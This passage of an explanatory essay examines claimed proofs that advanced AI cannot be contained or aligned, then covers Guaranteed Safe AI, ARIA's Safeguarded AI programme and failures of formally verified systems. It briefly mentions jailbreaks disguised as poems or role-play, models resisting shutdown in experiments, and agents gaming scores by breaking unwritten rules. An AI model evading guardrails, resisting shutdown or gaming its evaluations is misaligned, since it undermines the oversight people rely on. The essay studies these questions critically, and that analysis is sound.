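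For debate, developers can measure the constant on problems whose answers they already know. Suppose they need 40 human questions to reach the accuracy they want on arguments of 100 steps, and still need about 40 at 1,000 and 10,000 steps. That would be good evidence about how many questions they would need with the same debaters on similar problems. They would have to repeat the measurement with more capable debaters, because those might produce obfuscated arguments that the weaker ones could not.

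## Has anyone proved that advanced AI cannot be controlled?

Several researchers have tried to prove that it is impossible to check, align or contain a sufficiently advanced AI. Such a proof would be a strong reason to stop building these systems rather than keep trying to make them safe. Some of the published proofs are correct, but none shows that any particular AI system is uncontrollable.

### How a perfect harm-checker would solve the halting problem

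The best-known argument starts from the halting problem, the task of deciding whether a given program, run on a given input, will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly in every case. Suppose someone had such a program, Halts. They could then write another program, Contrary, that runs Halts to predict whether Contrary itself will stop, and then does the opposite. Halts would be wrong in either case, because Contrary runs forever if Halts outputs "it stops" and stops if Halts outputs "it runs forever".

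Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, whose journal version appeared in 2021, turn this into a result about harm. They imagine a function Harm(R, D) that takes any program R and any input D and always answers correctly, in a finite time, whether running R on D will harm humans. They then describe a program called HaltHarm, which takes any program T and its input I and does the following:

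1. It runs T on I inside the computer, where T can't affect anybody.
2. If T stops, it carries out an action that harms people.

HaltHarm harms people if and only if T stops. A program that computed Harm could therefore determine whether T stops by checking whether HaltHarm is harmful. Since no program can solve the halting problem, no program can compute Harm.

For example, Goldbach's conjecture states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Let T test these even numbers in order and stop at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. If the conjecture is false, T eventually stops and HaltHarm hurts people; otherwise T runs forever and HaltHarm is harmless. To judge this short program correctly, Harm would have to determine whether Goldbach's conjecture is true.

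Alfonseca and colleagues also cite Rice's theorem, which extends the result to almost any question about what programs do. For example, no program can decide, for every program, whether it ever prints the word "yes". The same is true of any other property of a program's outputs that some programs have and others lack. The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as whether it has fewer than 1,000 lines, which a computer can easily check.

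### What the halting argument leaves open

The proof by Alfonseca and colleagues is valid. It shows that every harm-checker that always gives an answer is wrong about some program. But that program may differ for each checker, so it doesn't follow that a single program defeats them all. Roman Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* (2020), which holds that powerful AI systems are uncontainable, notes that Alfonseca and colleagues prove their result only for arbitrary programs.

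Proofs of safety have a related limit. For any consistent set of axioms strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, there is a harmless program that nobody can prove harmless from those axioms. One example is a program that searches for a contradiction in the axioms and would hurt people only if it found one. Someone who accepts stronger axioms may be able to prove this program harmless, and no developer needs to build it.

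Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with "busy beavers". A busy beaver is the simple machine that writes the most symbols on a blank tape before it stops, among all machines with the same number of internal states. No program can identify busy beavers in general. For five states, the best known candidate was a machine from 1989 that writes 4,098 symbols in 47,176,870 steps. As of 2016, researchers believed that about 40 other five-state machines would run forever but had not proved it. In 2024 an online collaboration settled every remaining case with a proof checked by the proof assistant Coq, confirming that the 1989 machine is the five-state busy beaver. So people can sometimes answer an undecidable question for every machine in a large class. But settling the five-state case took 35 years, and some six-state machines lead to problems resembling the Collatz conjecture, a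 notoriously hard question about whole numbers.

The theorem also depends on a strict definition of containment. Alfonseca and colleagues call a superintelligence containable if some control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm and allows it to act otherwise. A strategy that sometimes blocks a harmless action fails this definition. The theorem therefore rules out perfect containment without false alarms, but containment that allows them may still be possible. Linux already accepts false alarms when it checks small programs that users want to run in the operating system's core. Its verifier rejects any program unless it can establish that the program will finish and stay within its permitted memory, so it rejects some safe programs too. A similar rule might make a capable AI useless by blocking nearly everything it tries, but the halting argument doesn't show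 how many false alarms there would be.

To extend the result from programs in general to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine can simulate any program and that its programming language includes an operation that harms people. They quote Turing's remark that a man with paper, pencil and rubber is in effect a universal machine. But the ability to simulate any program isn't enough for the proof. A clerk could work through any program by hand and never hurt anyone, whatever the result, so the correct answer for the clerk is always "harmless". HaltHarm is different because it is written to do harm when its calculation ends. If an AI would obey any such instruction, no checker can sort all its inputs correctly, which is a good reason not to build that AI. The assumption doesn't show that every capable AI would obey.

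Turing's theorem doesn't apply to real computers, because it assumes an unlimited tape and their memory is finite, but this doesn't make them any easier to check. A closed computer with M bits of memory has 2ᴹ possible states. If it runs for more than 2ᴹ steps, it must have repeated a state, so it will loop forever. The halting problem for such a computer is therefore decidable in principle. But 300 bits already give about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

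### Building systems that people can check

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept Rice's theorem and conclude that developers should stop trying to verify arbitrary models. Developers can instead start with a few components that provably have the desired property and combine them only in ways that preserve it. Suppose the property is that the output lies between 0 and 1. Averaging two such outputs preserves it, but adding them may not, since 0.7 and 0.6 make 1.3. By repeating the permitted operations, developers can build any number of systems with the property without verifying each one.

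Their 2024 preprint, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, also describes a filter. A judge function takes the model's input and output and returns "true" if the output is acceptable. If it returns "false", the system gives a default answer that the judge accepts. This works for any model that always finishes, such as an ordinary neural network, which performs a fixed number of operations. An agent that runs a network in a loop may never finish, so Melo and colleagues add a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a set number of steps.

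Despite the paper's title, a question about a machine's behavior can be undecidable even if the machine always halts. Consider a program that takes a number n, runs some other program T for n steps, and prints 1 if T has stopped by then and 0 if it hasn't. It finishes for every n, but deciding whether it ever prints 1 means deciding whether T ever stops. A single time limit for all inputs removes this problem, because a program can read only so much input in a limited time. That leaves a finite number of cases to check, though often a huge one. A network that reads just 64 black-and-white pixels has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion a second would take about 585 years. The filter avoids this search by judging only the outputs that the model actually produces.

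Melo and colleagues' reply answers the halting argument, but their filter is only as reliable as its judge. They acknowledge that halting doesn't guarantee alignment and that the main practical difficulty is defining the judge. Their example is a network that scores how likely a picture is to show a cat, with a final step that forces the score to lie between 0 and 1. This provably works, even if the network gives every dog a score of 0.99. For an agent that sends emails, the judge would have to predict what the recipients will do and detect when a series of individually acceptable emails adds up to fraud.

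### Perfect safety in *The Alignment Trap*

Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, claims that alignment through machine learning is logically impossible, and supports this with five "pillars of impossibility". The argument relies mostly on defining a policy as perfectly safe only if it does no harm on any possible input. Almost nothing people use meets this standard. Yao puts commercial aviation at about "six nines" of safety, or one failure in a million. Yao replies that society will demand ever lower error rates as AI becomes able to do more damage, and argues that the results also cover small tolerances such as one error in a billion.

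The argument about computation begins with a logical formula that has m yes-or-no variables. Yao constructs a policy that takes a combination of values for these variables as input and acts safely exactly when they make the formula true. The policy is perfectly safe only if the formula is true for all 2ᵐ combinations. Checking this is coNP-complete, which means it belongs to a class of problems with no known method that is fast in every case. If the formula is ever false, the policy fails on at least one of the 2ᵐ inputs, so the proof also covers checks that tolerate a failure rate below 1 in 2ᵐ.

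Yao says a tolerance of one in a billion falls in the intractable region for any sufficiently complex system. But the proof covers that tolerance only when m is at most 29, which means there are at most 537 million inputs, and an ordinary computer can try them all. For larger m, testers can use random inputs. If 3 billion of them produce no failures, the testers can be about 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below one in a billion, however large m is.

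Random tests work only if the inputs in use resemble those in the test. Yao's better point is that an attacker, or a capable AI with bad goals, would search for the rare inputs that cause failure, which is a good reason to want worst-case guarantees. But coNP-completeness concerns the hardest policies in a family, and developers can choose a design that is easier to verify, such as one with a filter.

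Yao's argument also relies on the claim that safe networks have zero volume among all possible networks, just as a line has zero area on a sheet of paper. A counterexample is a network that takes an input x between 0 and 1 and outputs w times x, where only outputs above 1 do harm. Every w up to 1 is safe, including all negative values, so the safe networks have more than zero volume. Yao wrongly assumes that an arbitrarily small change can make any safe network unsafe, even one with some margin to spare. To extend the claim to policies with small errors, Yao then treats policies with an error rate of at most, say, 1 per cent as a subset of those with an even lower limit, but the policies with the lower limit are the subset.

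Yao's own simulation also conflicts with the claim of zero volume. Of 50,000 random policies, 186 (0.372 per cent) had a hazard probability below the chosen threshold of 1 per cent. That is a small share, but developers don't pick policies at random. These are errors of reasoning, so a proof assistant would help here. Yao reported in June 2025 that a Lean version was in progress, and neither step would pass Lean's checks.

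Yao also counts policies. There are 65,536 possible policies for answering "yes" or "no" to 16 inputs, and if exactly one of these is safe, safe policies are very rare. But if safety requires only that the policy answer "no" to one dangerous request, half of the policies, 32,768, are safe. The number of safe policies depends on how much of a policy's behaviour the definition of safety fixes, much as the number of reward functions that favoured shutdown depended on how the modeller divided up the off state.

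The pillars are based on what Yao calls the Enumeration Paradox. According to Yao, developers use machine learning because they can't list all the rules for a task, but to teach a rule safely they would need a complete set of examples, which would require the list. The same reasoning would imply that a network can't learn to read handwriting, since nobody can list every way to write a 7. Networks sometimes make mistakes, but they read handwriting well because they generalise to shapes they haven't seen. The paradox shows at most that examples alone can't guarantee that a network will never make mistakes.

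### A theorem about compression

*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) studies guardrails, the rules and filters that decide which prompts a chatbot will answer. Vassilev, who works at the US standards agency NIST, concludes that for any set of guardrails, some adversarial prompts will evade it. The proof adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974.

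Chaitin's version concerns how far one can compress a string of symbols. A very short program can print a million zeros, but for most strings of a million random digits, every program that prints the string is nearly as long as the string itself. Now suppose a reliable proof-checker could verify, for some string, that no program shorter than a billion bits prints it. A program could then search through all possible proofs, find the first one that establishes such a claim, and print the string it concerns. This program would be far shorter than a billion bits, since writing down the number "one billion" takes only 30 bits, so the claim would be false. A reliable checker can therefore never verify a claim of this sort, although infinitely many are true.

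Vassilev applies this to the prompts that a policy blocks. Vassilev introduces the theorem with the example of checking that "x is an adversarial prompt" that the policy deems unacceptable. The proof, however, is about checking that every algorithm that outputs x is longer than n bits. It shows that a checker can't always verify how compressible a blocked prompt is, which doesn't imply that a guardrail lets any harmful prompt through.

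A crude filter that blocks every prompt containing the word "bomb" shows the difference. A computer can apply this rule perfectly by searching for the word, even though infinitely many prompts contain it and Chaitin's result therefore applies to them. Vassilev's proof even relies on recognising blocked prompts, because its search program goes through them one at a time. Vassilev also gives a version for prompts of limited length. In one of its two cases, the statement that the checker fails to prove is false, so the checker is right not to prove it.

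Real guardrails do fail, and Vassilev describes why. People want guardrails to enforce policies like "don't help anyone build a bomb", but an attacker can disguise a request for that help as a poem, a role-play or a picture made of keyboard characters. A question about how people break banks' encryption could come from a historian, a student or a thief. Vassilev cites recent findings that attacks through prompts succeed against AI agents almost every time. Even without the theorem, those findings support Vassilev's practical advice to keep searching for new attacks and updating the guardrails.

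Other papers reach an impossibility result by assuming that control requires prediction. Haider's *The Impossibility of AI Containment* defines complete control as full predictability together with total adherence to safety requirements. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* uses the theorems of Gödel and Turing to argue that sufficiently expressive AI will behave unpredictably. But people can limit what a machine does without predicting exactly what it will do. A lottery operator can't predict which ball will come out, but knows it will be one of those in the drum.

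### Machines that maintain themselves

Forrest Landry, a systems theorist, and Remmelt Ellen, who has spent years explaining Landry's reasoning to AI safety researchers, make an argument based on evolution. They hold that machinery that learns, repairs itself and makes its own parts without human help would eventually make Earth uninhabitable for people, even if it started out with human-friendly goals. They call this substrate-needs convergence because they expect the machinery to drift towards whatever its physical material, or substrate, needs.

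Their definition of alignment is deliberately minimal. Ellen calls an AI aligned if its continued existence, in some modified form, doesn't eventually change the world so much that existing humans couldn't survive. Landry calls an AI "not aligned" if its continued existence is certain to cause such changes everywhere on Earth and so drive humanity extinct. This avoids disputes about human values, but critics have found gaps. An AI that killed everyone and then broke down a year later might not count as unaligned, because it would not continue to exist. An AI that made Earth uninhabitable in a trillion years would count as unaligned, although the outcome could be very good. Ellen has clarified that the argument is about extinction within roughly 500 years. Landry's wording also requires proof that extinction is certain, not just likely.

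*What if Alignment is Not Enough?* lays out the argument in nine steps, and aims only to show that it is plausible. No system can sense, model and control everything it affects, so self-modifying machinery will have effects it can't foresee. Some of its parts will come to act in ways that help them persist and multiply, and selection will favour those parts. No system can exert enough control to prevent this, so parts that serve their own growth will gradually replace parts that serve the original goals. The machines will also need conditions that kill living things, such as the heat and chemicals used to make silicon chips, and they will outcompete biological life.

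To illustrate the selection step, suppose an AI runs a huge fleet of repair robots, and one robot in a million has learned to order slightly more spare parts than it needs. If this habit lets it leave 1 per cent more copies than other robots in each round of manufacturing, robots with the habit will be as common as the rest after about 1,400 rounds, even if neither people nor robots intend this. But if inspectors find and remove 2 per cent of these robots in each round, their numbers relative to the rest will fall by about 1 per cent a round, and the habit will die out. The habit spreads only if selection is faster than correction. In their fifth step, Landry and Ellen claim that, for some harmful changes, correction must always be slower than selection.

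In *The Control Problem* and the discussion beneath it, Ellen gives several reasons to believe this. A control system has to detect a change, predict its effects, compare them with a standard and correct them, and each stage has limits:

- Interactions multiply faster than parts. A thousand parts form about 500,000 pairs, and 2,000 parts form about 2 million. The controller is itself made of parts that need watching.
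- It is harder to say what counts as an error at higher levels. A flipped bit is clearly an error, but a network may have a hidden response to a rare input that no known test reveals.
- Checking takes time, and the effects of a change can spread before the check is complete.
- Small effects can grow. Tiny errors about the positions of three orbiting bodies can eventually ruin a forecast of their paths.

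Ellen infers from these limits that selection can act on far more physical effects than any control system can track. This is probably true, but it doesn't establish the fifth step. A thermostat can't track the molecules in a room, yet it keeps the temperature within a narrow range because it measures and corrects the one quantity that matters. A controller could likewise measure the oxygen in the air or the total number of robots without knowing why either was changing. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* frames the same issue as whether the world is more like a gas, whose pressure is predictable although its molecules move chaotically, or like three orbiting bodies, whose long-term motion is generally unpredictable. Defenders reply that nobody can know in advance which quantities matter, and cite the Boeing aircraft that lost a door panel in flight despite layers of inspection. The accident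 shows that control sometimes fails, but the argument is sound only if control fails in every possible design.

### Necessity, error correction and time

Critics have therefore argued that the outcome Landry and Ellen describe is plausible but not necessary. For example, machines could use the rest of the solar system, or live in symbiosis with biological life. People resist strong incentives for long periods, as Hindus in India do by not eating cows, and a superintelligent civilisation might do so more reliably. One critic also pointed out that it is easy to describe simple worlds in which a controller succeeds, so the argument must identify what makes success impossible in ours.

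Ellen replies that cows need much the same environment as humans, but machines don't. He adds that some machines would stay on Earth even if most left, and that even a few could end human civilisation. These replies make the danger more believable, but he still assumes that nothing could hold back the few that stay.

Another objection, from information theory, is that selection needs variation, and error-correcting codes can make accidental variation as rare as one likes over any finite time. If each copy of a stored bit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, a majority vote among three independent copies has about a 3 in a million chance of being wrong. With five copies the chance falls to about 1 in 100 million, and with seven to about 1 in 30 billion. Ellen answers that this works for a message sent through a known channel, but that a learning machine changes its own code on purpose and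 meets situations its designers never considered.

That answer is right about learning, because a system that treated every change as an error would learn nothing. But an AI could store its main goal and a supervising program under heavy error correction, and let the supervisor block any change it couldn't verify. The Linux verifier follows the same policy, and like it, the supervisor would block some harmless changes. Ellen doubts that the supervisor would last, since selection would favour parts that evade or weaken it. Whether it lasted would depend on how good it was and how fast the machinery changed, which are not matters of logic.

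A disaster that remains possible every year will not necessarily happen eventually. If the chance starts at one in a million and halves each year, the total chance stays below 2 in a million forever. If the chance stays at one in a million every year, disaster becomes nearly certain over tens of millions of years, but the total chance over 500 years is only about 0.05 per cent. Landry and Ellen therefore need an estimate of the yearly rate to conclude that extinction will happen within 500 years.

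### The attempt to write a theorem

Landry wrote his original reasoning in his own notation, which few others can follow, so Ellen set up a project with Anders Sandberg, who is known for work on existential risk, to put part of it into ordinary mathematics. The project's description, *Formalize the hashiness model of AGI uncontainability*, acknowledges that nobody had yet proved uncontainability in mathematical notation from empirically sound premises.

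Sandberg's proposed model represents the AI and the system that keeps it aligned as functions that turn strings of 0s and 1s into other strings. The functions differ in complexity and in "hashiness", or how thoroughly they mix information. With a very hashy function, changing one bit of the input scrambles the whole output, so the only way to get a desired output is trial and error. For example, finding an input whose output begins with 20 zeros takes about a million attempts. The hope was to prove that, as the AI's behaviour becomes more complex and hashy, the resources needed to keep it within bounds become impossible to obtain.

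The project aimed to draft at least one paper by the following April, but no finished paper appears to have come out of it. Its description leaves the convergence on human extinction to later work, so even a successful theorem would have covered only the failure of control. The researchers would also have had to show that real AI systems are hashy in the relevant way. The shutdown experiments give mixed evidence on that, since wording mattered a great deal, but one clear instruction stopped the tested models from resisting. Engineers also try to design systems whose behaviour changes smoothly and predictably, and the researchers would need to explain why those efforts must fail.

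### A prize for impossibility, and a proof of existence

In 2023 a writer on an AI safety forum proposed a prize of perhaps $10 million for a proof that alignment is impossible. The writer compared this to the Manhattan Project's calculation of whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. A clear proof would give governments a strong reason to restrict AI, and if nobody found one, the prize would not be paid. The writer recognised that the organisers would first have to define "alignment" and "AGI" (artificial general intelligence). They would also have to specify which systems the proof must cover. If the rules were badly worded, Alfonseca and colleagues' theorem might win, because it is a correct proof that no checker works for every program. The Manhattan Project physicists answered a narrower question, whether burning air would produce energy faster than it lost it, using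 what they knew about real nuclear reactions.

By contrast, there is an "existence proof" that aligned superintelligence is possible. If a machine receives and sends a limited number of characters over its lifetime, there are finitely many rules it could follow for choosing what to send. Each rule leads to some outcome or range of possible outcomes, and at least one rule is at least as good for humanity as every other. A large enough table could store that rule, so a program that follows it exists. Mathematicians call this proof nonconstructive because it shows that the program exists without showing how to find it.

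This argument needs the same checks as the impossibility proofs. It assumes that one can rank all outcomes by how good they are for humanity. This is a form of the completeness axiom, and people disagree about such rankings. The best available outcome might still be a bad one. "Superintelligence" here includes a table too large to fit in the universe, and "aligned" means only that the table's outputs have good effects. The argument doesn't refute Landry and Ellen, because the table never learns, wears out or makes spare parts. It is also compatible with Rice's theorem, since safe programs can exist even though no general test can identify all of them.

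## Can a proof of safety cover an AI that acts in the physical world?

Developers can avoid the halting problem by building only systems that they know how to verify. But the properties they verify this way mostly concern a program's outputs, and people care about the effects of those outputs. A filter can guarantee that a robot never receives a speed command above 1.5 metres per second, but whether the robot injures anyone also depends on its brakes, the floor and the people nearby. Supporters of a research agenda called Guaranteed Safe AI want the proof to cover these things too.

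### A world model, a specification and a verifier

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues named the agenda and grouped several earlier proposals under it. They argue that tests alone can't justify high confidence in a powerful AI. For example, testers spent months on ChatGPT, but users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release. Dalrymple and colleagues want AI developers to follow the example of bridge builders. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and builders have since used a better theory of structures to cut the failure rate to below 0.4 per cent per decade.

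Their proposal has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, or a limit on the probability of failure, showing that the system meets the specification in the world model. People supply this world model separately and should be able to inspect it, whereas the one in Richens and colleagues' theorem was something an observer could recover from an agent's behaviour.

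Suppose a warehouse robot travels at 1.5 metres per second. It takes half a second to react to a person and then one second to brake, so it covers 1.5 metres before it stops. The specification is that the robot must never touch anyone while moving. In the world model, people can walk in any direction at up to 2 metres per second and turn at any time. A person can therefore cover at most 3 metres while the robot is stopping. If the robot starts to stop whenever someone comes within 4.5 metres, and stays still until they have moved away, it always stops in time.

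This proof doesn't require a theory of why people walk where they do. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend the same approach for people and other things too complicated to predict. The model gives a set of possible behaviours without assigning them probabilities, and the verifier has to check them all. Engineers call a simplified model a sound abstraction if it includes everything that can really happen, though logicians use "sound" differently. The warehouse model is sound in the engineers' sense if nobody ever moves faster than 2 metres per second.

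Each component can be weak or strong, and Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options on scales:

| Component | What it must deliver | A weak version | A strong version |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | What would happen after each output, in enough detail to express the specification | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | A model proved to be a sound abstraction of the laws of physics |
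| Specification | An exact statement of which effects are acceptable | Rules in English that an AI interprets | A hand-written formal definition of a broad property such as harm |
| Verifier | A guarantee with a number attached | Ad hoc tests | A proof that the chance of failure is below a stated limit |

Most of the strongest entries are still aspirations. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists sound abstractions of physical laws as a research direction but notes that they "remain challenging to construct". Work on the verifier is further along. A program of a few hundred lines can check a proof of any length, so people can let an AI search for the proof without having to trust that AI. Dalrymple and colleagues accept a method that would have to run forever to cover every case only if it shows how much it has covered after a finite time.

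### From power grids to firewalls

The largest attempt to carry out the agenda is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body. It began in mid-2024 under Dalrymple and is due to finish at the end of 2027. Its aims have changed considerably. The original plan was to have frontier AI do valuable work in safety-critical areas under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would persuade people to let powerful AI act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies the AI's proposed actions.

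In November 2025 ARIA stopped selecting a team to build specialised AI for the programme. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that frontier models had improved faster than expected, so the necessary abilities would probably arrive anyway. Ammann, who has succeeded Dalrymple as director, reports in the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that the £18 million set aside for the specialised AI went to tools for writing models and checking proofs. Ammann adds that international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely.

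ARIA also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems, though the first-round projects, including one on pharmaceutical supply chains, will run to their scheduled end. On the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, the agency says that AI progress disproved its hypothesis that dangerous dual-use AI might not become openly available. The applications it now funds are eight cybersecurity projects, which share £22 million. It still hopes to reach other areas, including energy grids and clinical trials.

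Nobody has shown, by trying to build one, that a gatekeeper for a power grid can't work. But ARIA's programme will now produce less evidence about physical systems than it was meant to, and more about software. *Safeguarded AI* (2026), ARIA's call for cybersecurity proposals, explains why software is easier to model. An attack that consists only of sending bits to a machine has a limited number of ways in, and engineers can in principle describe them all. The call excludes phishing, misconfigured systems, tampering by suppliers and leaks through physical effects. By its figures, purely digital attacks account for 30 to 40 per cent of the cost of cyberattacks.

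The other obstacle has been the amount of work verification takes. Verifying seL4, the small core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, or roughly 340 lines per person per year. AI is reducing that work. The call cites a benchmark of 12,504 formal specifications on which language models wrote verified programs for 82 per cent of the tasks in one verification language, Dafny, and 27 per cent of those in another, Lean. ARIA doesn't rely on the proofs alone. Each project works in eight-week cycles, and in the seventh week an independent team tries to break what the project has verified.

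### Where verified software has failed

Engineers have used verified software long enough to have a record of how it fails. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three systems that keep copies of data on several servers. Each had a machine-checked proof that its servers follow a protocol for keeping the copies consistent. The researchers read the code, fed the systems faulty network traffic and looked for errors both in the programs and in what the proofs depended on.

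The team found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the shim layer, the unverified code that connects a verified program to the network and the disk. Three were in the verification tools and two in the specifications. None was in the protocols, although the team searched for more than eight months and looked specifically for protocol bugs, which are common in mature systems without proofs.

One of the three systems, Chapar, is supposed to ensure that anyone who can see an effect can also see its cause, so a user who can see a reply should also see the message it answers. Its developers verified the algorithm on the assumption that the network was reliable, but Chapar's servers exchanged updates by a method that can deliver the same packet twice. When an old packet arrived a second time, the server applied it again and overwrote the newer message. A user could then see the reply but not the message it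 answered. In another system, Verdi, the server crashed when a client's request arrived in two pieces, because the unverified code could only handle requests that arrived whole. One bug in the verification tools was in one way worse, because it could lead them to pass incorrect programs.

If a proof is correct, any failure must come from one of its assumptions, so it is not very surprising that the bugs were there. The study adds evidence that the proofs were correct, since eight months of searching found no errors in them. Fonseca and colleagues also found that all the bugs lay in a few hundred lines of code at the boundary between verified and unverified components. That finding is less certain because they excluded bugs in the operating systems and the hardware. The three systems were also research prototypes.

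CompCert, a verified compiler in practical use, has a similar record. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) reports that none of the known problems was in the verified parts, and that most were in the last stage, which prints the instructions for the processor. CompCert also has far fewer bugs than ordinary compilers. Specifications can be wrong too. *Verifying Verified Code* (2021) describes serious errors in the specifications of a verified code library, some of which had survived for years. Some were checks that the program could never reach, so the verifier reported success because they could never fail.

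The best-known failure of this sort involved Wi-Fi. When a device joins a protected network, it exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on a secret key. Researchers had proved that this handshake keeps the key secret and that nobody can forge its messages. In October 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens published KRACK, an attack on the handshake that affected practically every device that used Wi-Fi.

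After the third message, the device installs the key and starts counting packets. It encrypts each packet with a stream of bits computed from the key and the packet's number, so it must never use the same number twice with one key. If an attacker blocks the fourth message, the access point resends the third. The device then reinstalls the key and restarts its count, as the Wi-Fi standard required.

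Suppose the stream for packet 1 is 0110, and scrambling flips each bit where the stream has a 1. The packet 1010 becomes 1100. After the restart, a different packet, 0011, gets the same stream and becomes 0101. The scrambled packets differ in their first and last bits, just as the originals do, because the shared stream cancels out. An attacker who can guess the first packet's contents can therefore read the second. Both proved properties still hold, since the key stays secret and nobody forges a message, but the proof did not cover how often a device may install a key.

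Hardware flaws can undermine a verified kernel. One of seL4's proofs shows that programs can't read each other's data from memory except through permitted channels, but it doesn't cover how long each operation takes. In January 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre, an attack on processors that guess what a program will do next and start on it early. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the results, but some data stay in its fast memory, and another program can work out what they were by timing its own reads. seL4's proof remained correct, but it didn't rule out such leaks. ARIA points out that manufacturers usually describe their processors' behaviour in hundreds of pages of ordinary prose, and that two chips can follow the same manual and behave differently.

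Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of their hardware. They propose extending the proofs down to the chips. Each extra layer would prevent some attacks, but the description of the lowest layer would still come from measurement.

Verification is still worth doing. In a US military research programme called HACMS, components that included seL4 withstood sustained attacks by professional testers on real vehicles, including a helicopter that carries a crew.

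### The requirement gap and the model gap

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides terms for this pattern. R is the recorded requirements, and M is the model of the environment. A proof can establish that a program satisfies R in every situation that M allows, but people want a program that satisfies their intent, I, in the real world, W. The requirement gap is the difference between I and R, and the model gap is the difference between M and W.

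The Wi-Fi handshake is an example of the requirement gap, because its users wanted private traffic and the proof was about the secrecy of a key. Spectre and the repeated packets in Chapar are examples of the model gap. The bugs in the verification tools are examples of what Krentsel and colleagues call the evaluation gap, where a check accepts a program that violates R within M. A correct proof from correct tools closes the evaluation gap completely, but a proof cannot close the other two.

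The two outer gaps need different repairs. A better simulation of warehouses would narrow the robot's model gap, but it wouldn't reveal that the specification omits what the robot might drop. Krentsel and colleagues classify recent failures of AI agents in the same terms. In some, an agent raised its score by breaking a rule so obvious that nobody had written it down. In others, developers wrongly assumed that a test environment was cut off from the internet.

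They argue that for systems open to a changing world, nobody can generally certify that either gap is closed. People recognise bad behaviour more easily than they can state the rule it breaks, and they often discover what they want only after seeing a system do something else. Reasoning inside M cannot reveal what M leaves out, and if engineers add more detail, the larger model may still leave something out. The world also changes after the proof, sometimes because of the system itself. For example, drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they learn that the cars always give way.

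Both gaps can close when people ask for a narrow enough guarantee. Suppose a circuit only has to add two 8-bit numbers and drop any carry beyond the eighth bit. R can specify the right answer for each of the 65,536 pairs of inputs, and M can include every pair. But the certificate then covers only the sums, not how long the circuit takes or how it behaves when it overheats. Spectre exploited the kind of property that such a certificate leaves out.

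### Numbers, cells and harm

Critics of Guaranteed Safe AI think these gaps are widest where its supporters most want guarantees. One critic, Hatfield-Dodds, maintains a widely used tool for testing programs on random inputs and does not oppose verification in general. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds first objects that even a language model with only a few billion parameters is far too large for verification tools.

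Computers store a model's parameters as floating-point numbers, which have limited precision. In the common 64-bit format, 10¹⁶ + 1 rounds to 10¹⁶, so (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, while (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1. A network adds up thousands of products at every step, and different chips may add them in different orders. A proof is easier if it treats the parameters as real numbers and uses the laws of real arithmetic, but it may then fail for the program that actually runs.

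This objection applies to careless proofs, but engineers can deal with rounding. They can prove a limit on the total rounding error and leave a margin at least that large. They can also reason directly about the floating-point operations, as hardware designers do when they verify a chip's division circuit. The size of the network is a harder problem, and supporters mostly avoid it. Dalrymple and colleagues don't require anyone to understand or verify the AI itself, as long as the verifier can check the system's outputs. In the warehouse, the proof covers the stopping rule, so the network that plans the robot's routes can be arbitrarily large and opaque.

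Hatfield-Dodds's deeper objection is that reality is partly unknown. A verifier that relies on a world model leaves the problem unsolved and has only "moved it around a bit", because somebody still has to show that the model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather list the specific threats and ask why each would or wouldn't occur.

Hatfield-Dodds and Dickson, in the 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, both illustrate the point with machines that make DNA to order. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro had proposed that such machines should come with a proof that they can't produce anything dangerous. Dickson notes that in 2022 one of the most advanced simulations of a living cell covered 20 minutes of a specially simplified cell's life. A human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells, and a virus can take years to do its harm. Even with a perfect simulation, somebody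 would have to measure the state of a body in enough detail to start the simulation.

Other harms are difficult even to define. To guarantee that a chatbot never spreads misinformation, its maker would have to write a specification that says what counts as misleading, and even a genuine photograph can mislead people if someone presents it out of context. The maker would also have to predict what strangers will believe in order to write the world model, without knowing whether a user will post an answer online, put it in a speech or email it to someone.

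Dickson also asks how anyone would know that a proof describes the machine they are using. The factory may have changed a component, and a customer who uses a chatbot over the internet cannot inspect the computer that runs it. Ammann accepts that this problem is open and lists it among the programme's research questions.

Dickson uses the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021, to illustrate how much verifying software can reduce risk. Engineers used a formal tool to rule out certain faults in the rover's landing software. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20 per cent of the risk to software. Perfect software would therefore cut the failure rate from about 50 per cent to about 40 per cent, which would be valuable but would leave most of the risk in place.

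### Narrow claims, wide margins and error rates

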